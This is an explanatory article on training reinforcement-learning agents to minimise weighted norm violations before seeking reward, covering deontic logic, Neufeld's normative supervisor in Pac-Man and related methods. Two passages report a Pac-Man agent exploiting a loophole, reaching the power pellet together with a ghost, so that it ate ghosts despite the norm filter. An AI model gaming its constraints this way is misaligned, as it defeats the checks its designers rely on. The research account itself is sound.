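# Weighted counts of norm violations as a reinforcement learner's first objective

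## What it means to rank norm violations above reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and, over many attempts, comes to favour the actions that bring the highest total. Suppose a courier firm trains the software of a driverless van this way and rewards it for fast deliveries. The van must also obey traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, keeping to the speed limit and staying off private roads. A reward for speed doesn't teach the software to follow these rules. Some of the rules can also clash. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, describes a car on a one-way street that leads to a private road. The car breaks a rule whether it drives on or reverses.

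One response is to count the violations, weight them by how much each rule matters, and have the agent keep the total as low as it can before it considers reward. Speed then decides only between routes with the same weighted total. Defining this precisely requires concepts from reinforcement learning and from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission.

### The agent's world

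Researchers model the environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (for a van, its position and the colour of the light ahead), the actions available in each state, a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). The probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For example, a van that turns into a side street might get through with probability 0.95 and find the way blocked with probability 0.05. A policy assigns an action to every state.

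To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each can expect, shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 a step after that. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. An agent that knew the best policy's Q-values would only need to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

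Q-learning estimates these values from experience. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives R and lands in s′, it corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent can make this update without knowing the transition probabilities. It stores its estimates in a table with an entry for every state and action, which soon grows too large. This is one reason experiments in this field mostly use small game worlds. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) begins to combine norm penalties with deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network.

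Traffic rules are written in terms of red lights and private roads, not coordinates or pixels. A labelled Markov decision process makes such terms available by attaching to each state the simple statements that are true there. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives a toy example in which one state is labelled "dog", another is labelled "dog" and "cold", and a third has no label. For the van, a label such as "private road" might hold in thousands of states, and a single norm would then cover them all.

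### Norms and violations

A norm is a rule that an agent can break, about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. A no-entry sign on a private road expresses a norm because the van can still drive past it, whereas a locked gate keeps the van out whatever its software does.

Giving way to an ambulance is an obligation. A prohibition, such as a ban on using private roads, is an obligation not to do something. Most norms are conditional: O(stop | red) means that stopping is obligatory when the light is red. Permissions matter mainly as exceptions to other norms, and leaving one unused is not a violation. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) points out that someone with permission to enter a room may still stay outside.

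"Counts-as" norms connect plain facts to the terms used in the rules. In an example from the same dissertation by Neufeld, driving at 65 kph counts as speeding. In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as theft unless the person is the manager. Without these norms, which look like mere definitions, a violation can go undetected. For example, a rule against violating patient privacy has no bearing on the fact that somebody opened file X until a further norm makes opening file X count as a violation of privacy.

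All these kinds of norm can apply to a single right turn. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a prohibition on proceeding at a red light and a permission to turn right at one if it is safe. The permission is an exception to the prohibition because turning right counts as proceeding. Other "counts as" norms define "safe", for instance that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. A normative system is a set of norms that apply together, along with any rule for settling conflicts among them. An agent violates a norm when it fails to do something obligatory or does something forbidden.

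A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when the agent violates another obligation. The standard example is the gentle murder, which Forrester published in 1984. You ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to do it gently. The norms still guide conduct after the agent violates the most important one. The gentle murderer and the brutal one both fail a yes-or-no test of compliance, but a violation count distinguishes them because the gentle murderer commits one violation and the brutal one commits two.

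The gentle murderer still has that one violation, which seems right for murder but less so for parts of the law. Neufeld's dissertation distinguishes such cases from compensatory ones, in which meeting the second obligation makes up for breaking the first. For example, a contract might require delivery by noon and, failing that, a fixed refund. A firm that delivers late and pays the refund has arguably made up for the delay, but a plain count still includes the violation.

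In a dilemma, every available course of action violates some norm. A person due at work and at their mother's birthday party at the same hour is in one, and so is the car on the one-way street. The car could have avoided its dilemma by taking a different street earlier. An agent can learn to avoid such dilemmas by adding up violations over the whole route. If it judges only its next action, it discovers the dilemma too late.

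### The cost of a policy

Let vᵢ(s, a) equal 1 if taking action a in state s violates norm i, and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be the positive weight of that norm. The violation cost of a policy π is then

C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The formula multiplies each violation at step t by the weight of its norm, adds the results and discounts the sum. It then adds the discounted sums over all steps and takes the expected value. If every weight is 1, the result is the expected discounted number of violations.

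Published versions count violations differently. Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) uses a weighted and discounted sum of this kind. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, keeps a separate discounted count for each norm. The long-run measure in Neufeld's 2024 paper counts the steps with at least one violation, so two violations in one step count as one. A norm with a deadline, such as "reach the market before sundown", cannot be checked from a single state and action, so researchers track it with temporal logic and automata.

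The agent then chooses a policy in two stages. It first finds the policies with the lowest violation cost, then picks from these the one with the highest expected task reward, meaning the reward for the job itself, apart from any norm. This is called lexicographic priority because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only to order words that share the first.

Suppose the van's discount factor is 0.9, running a red light has weight 5, and entering a private road has weight 1. The van can follow three policies. "Rush" runs a red light immediately and enters a private road two steps later, for a discounted violation count of 5 + 0.81 = 5.81. The other two take the main road and the ring road, which are both lawful, and the main road is quicker.

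| Policy | Violation cost | Task reward | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 5.81 | 20 | 14.19 |
| Main road | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Ring road | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An agent with lexicographic priority rules out Rush, then chooses the main road over the ring road. An agent that adds penalty and reward into one sum picks Rush, because the extra 8 points of reward outweigh the violations. The designer could double both weights, which would lower Rush's total to 8.38 and lead this agent to choose the main road as well. But if the firm later raised the bonus for speed, the agent might switch back to Rush. Neither change would alter the lexicographic choice.

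The lowest weighted violation count need not be zero. If roadworks closed both lawful routes, the van might still be able to wait one step for a green light and then cross the private road, for a count of 0.9³ = 0.729. It would choose this over Rush, however much reward it lost by waiting. So the method still gives an answer in a dilemma, where requiring full compliance would give none. Awkwardly, it also ranks never leaving the depot, which breaks no traffic rule, above any delivery round with even a small chance of a violation.

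Discounting is harder to justify for violations than for rewards. It does keep the total finite when the agent breaks a norm of weight w at every step forever. The sum is w/(1 − γ), or 10w with the γ of 0.9 used here. But at that γ, two violations seven steps from now count for only 0.96 of one violation of the same norm today, so the agent would choose the two later violations over the one now. Kasenberg and Scheutz set γ at 0.99, which means the two violations must be about seventy steps away before the agent prefers them, and they concede that the validity of discounting future wrongs is debatable. The alternatives they mention also have faults. A fixed time limit makes the agent short-sighted in much the same way, and averaging violations per step over an endless run gives temporary violations no weight.

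### Which acts to punish, and how heavily

According to Neufeld (2024), anyone who trains an agent with penalties must decide which state-action pairs to penalize and how large the penalty should be.

A programmer can list the punishable acts by hand when the only norm is a speed limit. This quickly gets difficult, as the right turn on red shows, and according to the same paper some earlier projects penalised whatever events their designers considered violations. Writing the norms in a formal logic makes the process systematic but leaves some judgements open. In the 2022 paper, Neufeld considers a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, under a norm against speeding and a stronger norm that requires it in this emergency. Neufeld sees no reason to punish the parent, who had no control over the conflict, but thinks a penalty might make sense for an agent whose earlier choices led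 to such a conflict.

The size of the penalty matters a great deal when penalty and reward are added into one sum, as in the example of the van's three policies. Under lexicographic priority, the overall scale of the weights doesn't matter, because doubling every weight doesn't change which policies have the lowest weighted violation count. The ratios between weights still matter. If the van must either run a red light or enter a private road at the same step, a weight of 5 for the light and 1 for the road makes it enter the road. Swapping the weights makes it run the light.

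Researchers have answered the two questions in four main ways:

- Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues remove forbidden actions from a trained agent's options at run time, using a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations that allows for exceptions.
- In the 2022 paper, Neufeld uses the prover's verdicts as penalties during training, so that the agent learns to avoid violations first and earn reward second.
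- Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm a weight and compute the behaviour with the lowest violation cost, which lets an agent suspend a minor norm to keep a serious one.
- Neufeld and colleagues have the designer rank the norms, and an algorithm then works out penalties large enough to enforce that ranking.

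## Removing forbidden actions at run time

Suppose a city closes three streets to delivery vans during school hours. If a courier firm's software learned traffic rules through penalties, the firm must retrain it, because the old rules are mixed in with everything else it learned about driving. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), written by researchers who train agents to follow norms, lists this retraining among the weaknesses of an earlier learning method. Hard filtering avoids retraining by keeping the traffic rules in a separate file. The firm trains the software only to deliver parcels, and a second program removes unlawful actions before each choice. When the streets close, the firm only has to add three lines to the file.

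Some norms become apparent only after training. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) gives the example of a car that obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) argues that explicit rules also make decisions easier to explain. A Q-table might give a low value to turning into a closed street, but that value could reflect a norm, a traffic jam or poor training. Anyone can read the rules in a file, and a theorem prover that works from them records which norms and facts led to each verdict. The agent also keeps the skills it has learned, since the filter changes its choice only when its preferred action breaks a norm.

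### How the logic proves an obligation

The filter needs a logic in which rules can have exceptions and one rule can outrank another. Neufeld and colleagues use defeasible deontic logic, with a theorem prover called SPINdle. A theory in this logic contains facts, rules about what counts as what, rules about what is obligatory, and a superiority relation that sets which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

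Neufeld's 2024 paper uses birds to illustrate rules of different strengths. A strict rule, such as sparrow → bird, has no exceptions. A defeasible rule, such as bird ⇒ fly, holds by default. A defeater can only block a conclusion, so penguin ⇝ ¬fly (¬ means "not") stops the prover from concluding that a penguin flies, without proving that it doesn't fly. Marking the arrow with an O makes a rule about obligations, so A ⇒ᴼ p means p is obligatory by default when A holds. A defeater marked this way works as a permission, because it cancels a prohibition without requiring anything.

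Neufeld and colleagues tested their filter on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats food pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander around. If Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" version, a norm forbids eating ghosts.

Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in column 2, row 5. The table slightly simplifies the rules.

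| Name | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| range | pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) → inNorthRange | A ghost in that cell counts as within reach of a move north |
| vegan | ⇒ᴼ ¬eat | Eating ghosts is forbidden |
| north | scared, inNorthRange, O(¬eat) ⇒ᴼ ¬North | If eating ghosts is forbidden and a scared ghost is within reach to the north, moving north is forbidden |
| amnesty | violated ⇝ᴼ eat | Once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, it may eat more |

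At the start of the game Pac-Man has eaten no ghosts, so "amnesty" doesn't apply. The two positions trigger "range", which yields inNorthRange. The "vegan" rule has no conditions and nothing opposes it, so the prover derives O(¬eat). All three conditions of "north" hold, so the prover derives O(¬North), a ban on moving north. The ghost might move away instead of into Pac-Man's path, but Neufeld and colleagues treat any move that could end in eating a ghost as if it did.

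In general, the prover can conclude that p is obligatory only if a strict or defeasible rule for p applies. Every rule for the opposite must also either fail to apply, because one of its conditions doesn't hold, or lose to a stronger applicable rule for p. If two defeasible rules conflict and neither is stronger, the prover derives neither obligation.

Now suppose Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. The supervisor adds the fact "violated" and keeps it for the rest of the game. This fact triggers "amnesty", which opposes "vegan", and "vegan" doesn't outrank it. The prover can no longer derive O(¬eat), so one of the conditions of "north" isn't met and Pac-Man may move north. If "vegan" were a strict rule, the permission would have no effect.

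To restore the ban near the end of the game, a designer could add the rule fewPellets ⇒ᴼ ¬eat and rank it above "amnesty". When few pellets remained, "amnesty" would still apply, but the new rule would override it. The prover would again derive O(¬eat), and from that the ban on moving north. The designer would have changed the agent's behaviour twice without retraining it.

### From a game state to a list of actions

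Neufeld and colleagues call their module the normative supervisor. It sits between the part of the agent that works out the current state and the policy that chooses an action. Neufeld's dissertation calls the procedure online compliance checking, and it runs as follows at every step:

1. The agent sends the supervisor its current state and its available actions. In Pac-Man these are the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the open moves among North, South, East, West and Stop.
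2. A front-end translator turns this information into facts.
3. A back-end translator turns the norms into rules. It writes out "counts as" rules only for the current situation, because SPINdle slows down as rules accumulate.
4. SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
5. The supervisor deletes the forbidden actions, and the policy picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

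For example, if the Q-values are 190 for North, 60 for East and 55 for Stop, Pac-Man without a supervisor goes north and eats the ghost. The supervisor deletes North, so Pac-Man goes east. The supervisor doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, only the current state and some basic mechanics of the game.

Much of the designer's work is connecting the norms to the agent's actions. The norm forbids eating, but Pac-Man can only move or stop. In the original supervisor, SPINdle has to derive a ban on the move itself, so the "north" rule turns a ban on eating into a ban on moving.

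This works for prohibitions but can fail for obligations. If either of two moves would fulfil an obligation, a rule that passed the obligation down to the moves would make both obligatory. But the agent can make only one move at a time, so an obligation to make one also forbids the other, and the theory contradicts itself. The dissertation therefore adds a second reasoner, which checks, for each available action, whether taking it would leave any obligation unmet. This reasoner can handle more kinds of norms, but it runs the prover once for every available action instead of once per step. To reduce this kind of computation, Neufeld's 2024 paper precomputes a "normative filter", a function that replaces the prover during training and operation.

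### When every action is forbidden

Pac-Man sometimes ends up in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. Moving in any direction or standing still could then result in eating a ghost. Deleting every forbidden action would leave no actions, so the supervisor looks for the "lesser evil".

It takes each action in turn, adds the supposition that this action is obligatory, and runs the prover again. Rules that forbid the action lose to the supposition, and SPINdle's log marks them as defeated. The log marks the rules that still go through as applied. The supervisor then computes

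score = number of applied rules − number of defeated rules

and keeps the action with the highest score. If several actions tie, the policy chooses among them. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from a principle that Kumārila, a seventh-century philosopher of the Mīmāṃsā school, discussed in connection with conflicting commands in the Vedas. According to this principle, one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

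The fallback score is close to a violation count, because each defeated rule forbids the action. But the score also gives credit for applied rules, so the supervisor can prefer an action that breaks more norms. For example, an action with three applied rules and two defeated ones scores 1, while an action with no applied rules and one defeated rule scores −1. Neufeld concedes in the dissertation that there is no general proof that this fallback minimises violations. The dissertation's second reasoner counts only unmet obligations, and Neufeld proves that it always picks an action with the fewest violations at that step.

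Counting also lets the supervisor handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added one to the vegan game: if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In one recorded position, Stop, West and East all broke the ban on eating ghosts. With the new norm added, West and East each broke two norms and Stop broke one, so the supervisor recommended only Stop.

The dissertation also describes a simple way to give an important norm more weight. Writing the norm twice makes breaking it count as two violations, as a weight of 2 would.

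*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes a successor to the supervisor that filters actions solely by counting violations. For each action, the filter adds up the obligations it would leave unmet and the prohibitions it would breach, then keeps only the actions with the lowest total. If some action complies with every norm, the lowest total is zero and the filter removes every action that would violate a norm. If none does, the filter keeps the actions with the fewest violations. The agent then picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value, which amounts to applying lexicographic priority to a single step instead of the whole run.

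### Records and explanations

Whenever no action complies, the supervisor also records the state, the available actions and the answer it gave the agent. An engineer can later resubmit that state to see which rules led to the answer.

Neufeld and colleagues used these records in a "vegetarian" version of the game, where only the blue ghost is off limits, and found that Pac-Man had eaten it without breaking any norm. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered the cell with the power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor approved the move, but the game makes ghosts scared as soon as Pac-Man reaches the pellet, and only then works out who eats whom. The researchers added a norm against entering a cell with a power pellet when a ghost is near, and the supervisor could enforce it without any change to the policy. But they had to diagnose the problem and write the norm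 by hand, and they acknowledge that a workable rule may not always exist.

Neufeld and van Berkel's version can also explain why the agent took one action instead of another. In their example, a taxi is carrying a passenger when a hurricane begins. The passenger asks to go east, towards a hotel, but the taxi goes west. The norms require the taxi to be at the passenger's destination and, because a hurricane counts as an emergency, to be somewhere safe. If the taxi is not yet at one of these places, it must at least head towards that place.

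Going west breaks three norms, since the taxi is not yet at either place and is heading away from the destination. Going east also breaks three, because it takes the taxi away from safety. The designers ranked safety above duty to the passenger, which breaks the tie. The explanation lists the facts and broken norms for each action, the rules behind them, and the ranking of safety over duty.

Such explanations cover only the filter's part of the decision. When several actions remain, the agent chooses among them by their Q-values, which are no easier to interpret than they would be without the filter.

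### Looking more than one step ahead

The supervisor checks only the agent's next action. Removing actions also makes the Q-values less reliable, because the agent learned them while it was free to break norms. For example, Pac-Man's Q-value for going east may depend on eating a ghost two moves later, which the supervisor won't allow.

Shielding, an older method from safe reinforcement learning, blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state, including harmless-looking ones that would leave the agent with no safe way to continue. The designer describes safe behaviour in linear temporal logic, and an algorithm builds the shield from this description and a model of the environment before the agent starts work. The supervisor needs no such model, but it can stop only actions that are themselves violations.

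The two methods also differ in what they can express. A typical safety requirement takes the form "always not p", so once p happens, the requirement is false for the rest of the run and gives no further guidance. Neufeld and colleagues argue that linear temporal logic can't properly represent contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the duty to murder gently if one murders at all. They also point out that the supervisor can take account of a new regulation while the agent is running, whereas a shield is fixed in advance.

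Adam and Eiter combine planning ahead with norms that can change after training. Their method, called policy fixing, searches for a new policy π′ that breaks a norm Φ as little as possible from time t onwards:

π′ = argmin over π″ of [ max over σ of Σ p(Φ, s, t′) ]

Here p is the penalty for violating the norm in state s at a later time t′, and σ is any possible course of events under the candidate policy π″. Among the policies with the lowest result, the method selects those closest to the agent's learned ranking of actions. Because the formula takes the maximum over σ, it scores each policy by its worst case, whereas the violation cost C(π) takes an average. A route with a 5% chance of a violation therefore gets the same score as one where that violation is certain.

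Solving this problem in full takes too much computation, so Adam and Eiter plan only k steps ahead and repeat the calculation as the agent moves. They use answer set programming, in which a programmer writes a problem as logical rules and a solver searches for solutions that satisfy them. In their running example, a grid game called Gardener, the agent heads for a target cell and kills any plant or frog it steps on. They add a norm against killing after training. One part of the program proposes a sequence of moves, and another checks it against everything the frogs might do. If no harmless sequence exists, the solver can accept violations with a penalty. In the sample program, avoiding violations has higher priority than following the learned policy, so the policy affects only the choice among equally harmless plans.

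With a fix that avoids all violations, the agent may never reach the target if frogs keep getting in the way. In their experiments, Adam and Eiter therefore use a "utility-based" fix, which subtracts penalties from expected reward, so norms no longer have strict priority.

They note that the normative supervisor amounts to their method with k = 1. This fairly describes how far the supervisor looks ahead, but they treat every norm as a condition that the agent must meet at every moment, while the supervisor's rules can include permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations. Adam and Eiter recommend policy fixes as an interim measure until the designers can train a new policy that accounts for the new norm.

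*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for deep reinforcement learning. The name refers to "on-the-fly teaching of ethical norms". Policy fixing requires only that the agent can rank its actions in each state, which a deep Q-network allows it to do.

### Preventing violations or allowing them

All these methods take options away from the agent, which seems to turn norms into rules it cannot break. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, call such rules constraints and hold that norms should tolerate exceptions. They argue that no one could write constraints for every situation outside a small, controlled environment. Their examples include a driverless taxi that breaks the speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog that refuses the command to go forward because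 a car is running a red light.

The normative supervisor falls somewhere between the two. The agent can't break a norm when a lawful action exists, however good the reason. If there is no lawful action, the supervisor treats the norms as breakable and looks for the least bad violation. A designer can provide for the taxi and the guide dog by adding a permission or ranking one rule above another, which is easier than retraining, but someone has to think of the exception beforehand. Without a rule for medical emergencies, the supervisor will hold the taxi to the speed limit even if the passenger's condition is getting worse.

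Slavkovik and colleagues add that disobedience can reveal a badly designed norm. A filtered agent provides less of this evidence, because it breaks a norm only when every available action would break one. The event recorder can show that two norms conflict, but it won't record a violation when the agent obeys a harmful norm.

The supervisor also can't let the agent break a minor norm now to avoid a serious violation later. If the van could avoid a crowded school crossing only by briefly entering a private road, the supervisor would remove the turn into that road, and the van would continue towards the crossing.

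## Learning to avoid violations first and earn reward second

When a filter blocks the turn into a private road, the van has to find another way from where it is. If it had learned about the road during training, it could have taken a different route from the start. Norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, makes this possible by turning the normative supervisor's verdicts into penalties during training.

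A simpler idea is to run the filter during training as well, so that the agent never practises forbidden actions. Neufeld's dissertation reports that this failed in a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost, which Pac-Man was forbidden to eat. The agent's Q-values started at 0, and forbidden actions kept that value because the agent never tried them. Once the filter was off, eating the ghost could therefore have a higher Q-value than permitted moves, some of which had negative values. With the filter left on, the agent still ate 138 ghosts per 1,000 games because it had learned to exploit the loophole in which Pac-Man and a ghost reach the power pellet together.

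### A separate reward for compliance

In norm-guided reinforcement learning, the agent receives two rewards after each action. One is the task reward. The other comes from what Neufeld calls the non-compliance function:

R_N(s, a) = −1 if taking action a in state s violates the norms, and 0 otherwise

In the 2022 version, an action violates the norms if the theorem prover, SPINdle, derives that it is forbidden. The agent learns separate tables of task Q-values, which estimate future task reward, and normative Q-values (Q_N), which estimate future penalties. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a lawful turn leads into a one-way street where the van must break a norm two steps later. The turn's normative Q-value is then −0.81, although a filter that checks only the next action would allow the turn.

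Neufeld (2024) calls a policy maximally compliant if no other policy has a higher expected normative total from any state. The agent's goal is to learn the maximally compliant policy that earns the most task reward.

To find such a policy, Neufeld uses thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a method that Gábor and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Vamplew and colleagues later simplified. It puts the objectives in order of priority and gives each one except the last a threshold, above which further improvement doesn't count. With one normative and one task objective, the agent chooses an action as follows:

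1. It looks up the normative Q-value of each available action and caps it at the threshold C, which gives min(Q_N, C).
2. It keeps the actions with the highest capped value.
3. Among these, it picks the one with the highest task Q-value.

A threshold below zero would give the agent leeway. With C = −0.5, actions with normative Q-values of −0.2 and −0.4 would both be capped at −0.5, and task reward would decide between them. Neufeld sets the threshold at 0. The cap then has no effect, because the agent receives only penalties or nothing, so normative Q-values can't exceed 0. As a result, the agent never chooses a higher expected penalty to gain task reward.

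### Why the size of the penalty doesn't matter

Suppose the designer changes the penalty from −1 to −10. Every policy's expected penalty becomes ten times larger. In general, if V_p is a policy's expected total under penalty p and V_q is its total under penalty q, then

V_p(s) = (p/q) · V_q(s)

Both penalties are negative, so p/q is positive. Multiplying every policy's total by the same positive number doesn't change which total is highest. Neufeld concludes that a policy maximally compliant under one negative penalty is maximally compliant under every negative penalty, and so uses −1.

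This works only because the agent compares penalties with other penalties. If it adds penalties and reward together, the size of the penalties matters again. In the earlier choice between Rush and the main road, rushing earned 8 more points but broke two norms. If both violations carried the same penalty, a van that added penalties to reward would rush unless each penalty exceeded about 4.42 points, which is the extra reward of 8 divided by 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 discounted violations. A lexicographic agent would take the main road even if each penalty were only 0.001 points.

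Adding the task and normative Q-values can still produce the right behaviour. Neufeld also trained an agent to maximise the task Q-value plus w times the normative Q-value. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had earlier shown that a suitable weight w exists and given a method for calculating it. In the small Pac-Man game, this agent and the lexicographic one learned the same policy. But a designer who uses the sum has to find a suitable weight, and may have to find another if the task reward changes.

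### The merchant who fights

The 2022 method treats all violations alike, and Neufeld noted at the time that this could cause problems with contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld's 2024 paper demonstrates the problem in a game called the Travelling Merchant. The merchant crosses a map to a market, extracting and picking up wood and ore along the way. It earns reward for collecting these goods and for the number it brings to market. Every move must take it closer to the market, so it can't obey the norms by staying at home.

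Bandits attack the merchant in certain dangerous areas. It can fight them off, hand over its goods by unloading them, or try to escape, which often fails. Without norms, the most profitable policy is to go through the dangerous areas and fight. Neufeld then adds the norms of a "pacifist" merchant:

- The merchant must not be in a dangerous area.
- If it is in one and under attack, it must negotiate.
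- Unloading its goods during an attack counts as negotiating.

On the first map, the merchant has to cross one dangerous area but can avoid another. The agent trained with the all-or-nothing penalty stayed out of the second area but fought the bandits in the first.

When the agent was in danger, fighting broke two norms and unloading broke only one, but each action received a penalty of −1. Their normative Q-values were therefore equal, so the agent chose between them by task reward and fought, which let it keep its goods. The all-or-nothing penalty had taught it to avoid danger where possible, but not to choose the action that broke fewer norms once it was in danger.

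### Counting the violations

Neufeld's fix starts with a broader definition of a violation. The 2022 version counts an action as a violation only if the action itself is forbidden, so, like the original filter, it has trouble with obligations that several actions could fulfil.

The 2024 definition considers what is true once the agent has acted. Neufeld gives the prover the labels of the current state, the negation of every label that doesn't apply, and the action taken. The set of violations is then

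viol(s, a) = { ¬l : the prover derives that l is obligatory but cannot derive l }

Here l is a literal, a simple statement such as "negotiate" or its negation. Suppose singing, like unloading, counts as negotiating. If the merchant sings, the prover derives "negotiate" from the "counts as" norm, so the merchant has met its obligation. If the merchant fights, the prover can't derive "negotiate", so there is a violation. It can't derive "not negotiate" either, because no norm defines fighting as a failure to negotiate, so the definition requires only that the prover fail to derive l, not that it derive the opposite.

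To count violations, the supervisor runs SPINdle once for the given state and action. It then goes through every literal in the theory and adds one to the count whenever that literal is provably obligatory and not provably true. For the merchant under attack, the result is:

| What is obligatory | Provable if it fights? | Provable if it unloads? |
|---|---|---|
| Not being in a dangerous area | No | No |
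| Negotiating | No | Yes |
| **Violations** | **2** | **1** |

This procedure counts unmet obligations, not broken rules. If two rules both require negotiating, a merchant that fights still incurs only one violation. A designer therefore can't double a norm's weight by writing it twice, although the original filter allows this. The second copy would need to use a separate term. For example, the designer could specify that fighting counts as "violent" and then add a ban on being violent.

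Computing the count takes almost no extra time. SPINdle's running time grows in proportion to the size of the theory, and one run provides both the count and the penalty, which is −1 whenever the count is above zero.

### Choosing in three stages

During training, the agent records the violation count of every action it tries in every state. It then chooses an action by keeping those with the best normative Q-value, narrowing these to the ones with the fewest immediate violations, and picking the one with the highest task Q-value. It breaks any remaining ties at random.

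An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the merchant's decision. In it, γ is 0.9, fighting or unloading gets the merchant out of danger straight away, and an escape attempt fails half the time.

| Action | Normative Q-value | Violations now | Task Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1 | 2 | 40 |
| Try to escape | −1.45 | 2 | 30 |
| Unload | −1 | 1 | 15 |

Trying to escape has the worst normative Q-value because a failed attempt means another step in danger, with an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The agent first rules out escaping, then rules out fighting, which breaks two norms, and chooses to unload. Without the middle stage, it would fight because fighting earns a higher task reward.

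Neufeld retrained the merchant with violation counting, and this time it unloaded its goods in the area it had to cross and avoided the other one.

A second experiment shows why the normative Q-value comes before the immediate count. Neufeld changed the map to include four dangerous areas. After crossing the first, the merchant could either cross the second and reach the market without further violations, or go around it and have to cross the other two. The trained agent entered the second area, so it crossed two dangerous areas instead of three, and it unloaded its goods whenever bandits attacked. A filter that checked only the next action would have sent it around the second area and into the other two.

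Discounting limits how far ahead the agent can plan to avoid violations. With a γ of 0.9, it would have gone around the second area if both later violations had been at least seven steps further on. The evidence also comes only from a simple game with three norms, and Neufeld shows the results as routes on a map, without averages over repeated training runs.

Neufeld's dissertation points out that the recorded counts start at 0, so an action the agent never tried in training appears lawful even if it violates a norm. The agent can try almost everything in a small game, but in a large one it will meet many situations for the first time after training.

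### What the guarantee covers

Neufeld proves that the three-stage policy minimises what the paper calls the expected non-compliance count:

ENCC(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (1 − compl(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

Here compl is 1 if the action at step t violates nothing, and 0 otherwise. The agent receives −1 at exactly the steps where compl is 0, so its expected normative total is the negative of the ENCC. A policy that maximizes this total therefore minimizes the ENCC. The two later stages don't change this, because they only choose among actions that are already the best by this measure.

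Neufeld describes this as minimising the expected number of violations, but the formula counts each step with a violation once, however many norms the agent breaks in it. The difference couldn't show up in the merchant experiments, because a merchant that unloads when attacked never commits more than one violation in a step.

Suppose a van has two routes. On the first, it turns into a private road without signalling during the road's quiet hours, breaking three minor norms in a single step. On the second, it breaks one norm now and one at the next step. With a γ of 0.9, the ENCC is 1 for the first route and 1.9 for the second, so the agent takes the route with three violations over the one with two.

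The second stage of the choice doesn't help here, because the agent has already ruled out the other route. Even when two routes have the same ENCC, the count helps only if the violations are immediate. For example, a left turn might lead to a step with three unavoidable violations and a right turn to a step with one, both three steps away. Both turns have a normative Q-value of −0.729 and neither breaks a norm now, so the van goes left if that turn earns more task reward.

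A penalty equal to the violation count would solve both problems. *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023) uses this penalty, so three violations in a step give a penalty of −3. The left turn would then have a value of −2.187 and the right turn −0.729, so the van would go right. Alcaraz also describes a normative Q-value of −n as representing n violations, though with discounting this is exact only for immediate violations.

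A plain count still treats all norms as equally important. Suppose that the two violations on the van's second route are red lights, each with a weight of 5, while each of the three minor violations has a weight of 1. The choice then depends on the penalty:

| Penalty at each step | Three minor violations at once | Two red lights in a row | The van's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 if there is any violation | −1 | −1.9 | Minor violations |
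| Minus the violation count | −3 | −1.9 | Red lights |
| Minus the weighted count | −3 | −9.5 | Minor violations |

The all-or-nothing penalty and the weighted one lead to the same choice here only by coincidence. If breaking the minor norms took two separate steps and running both red lights took only one, the all-or-nothing penalty would lead the van to run the lights.

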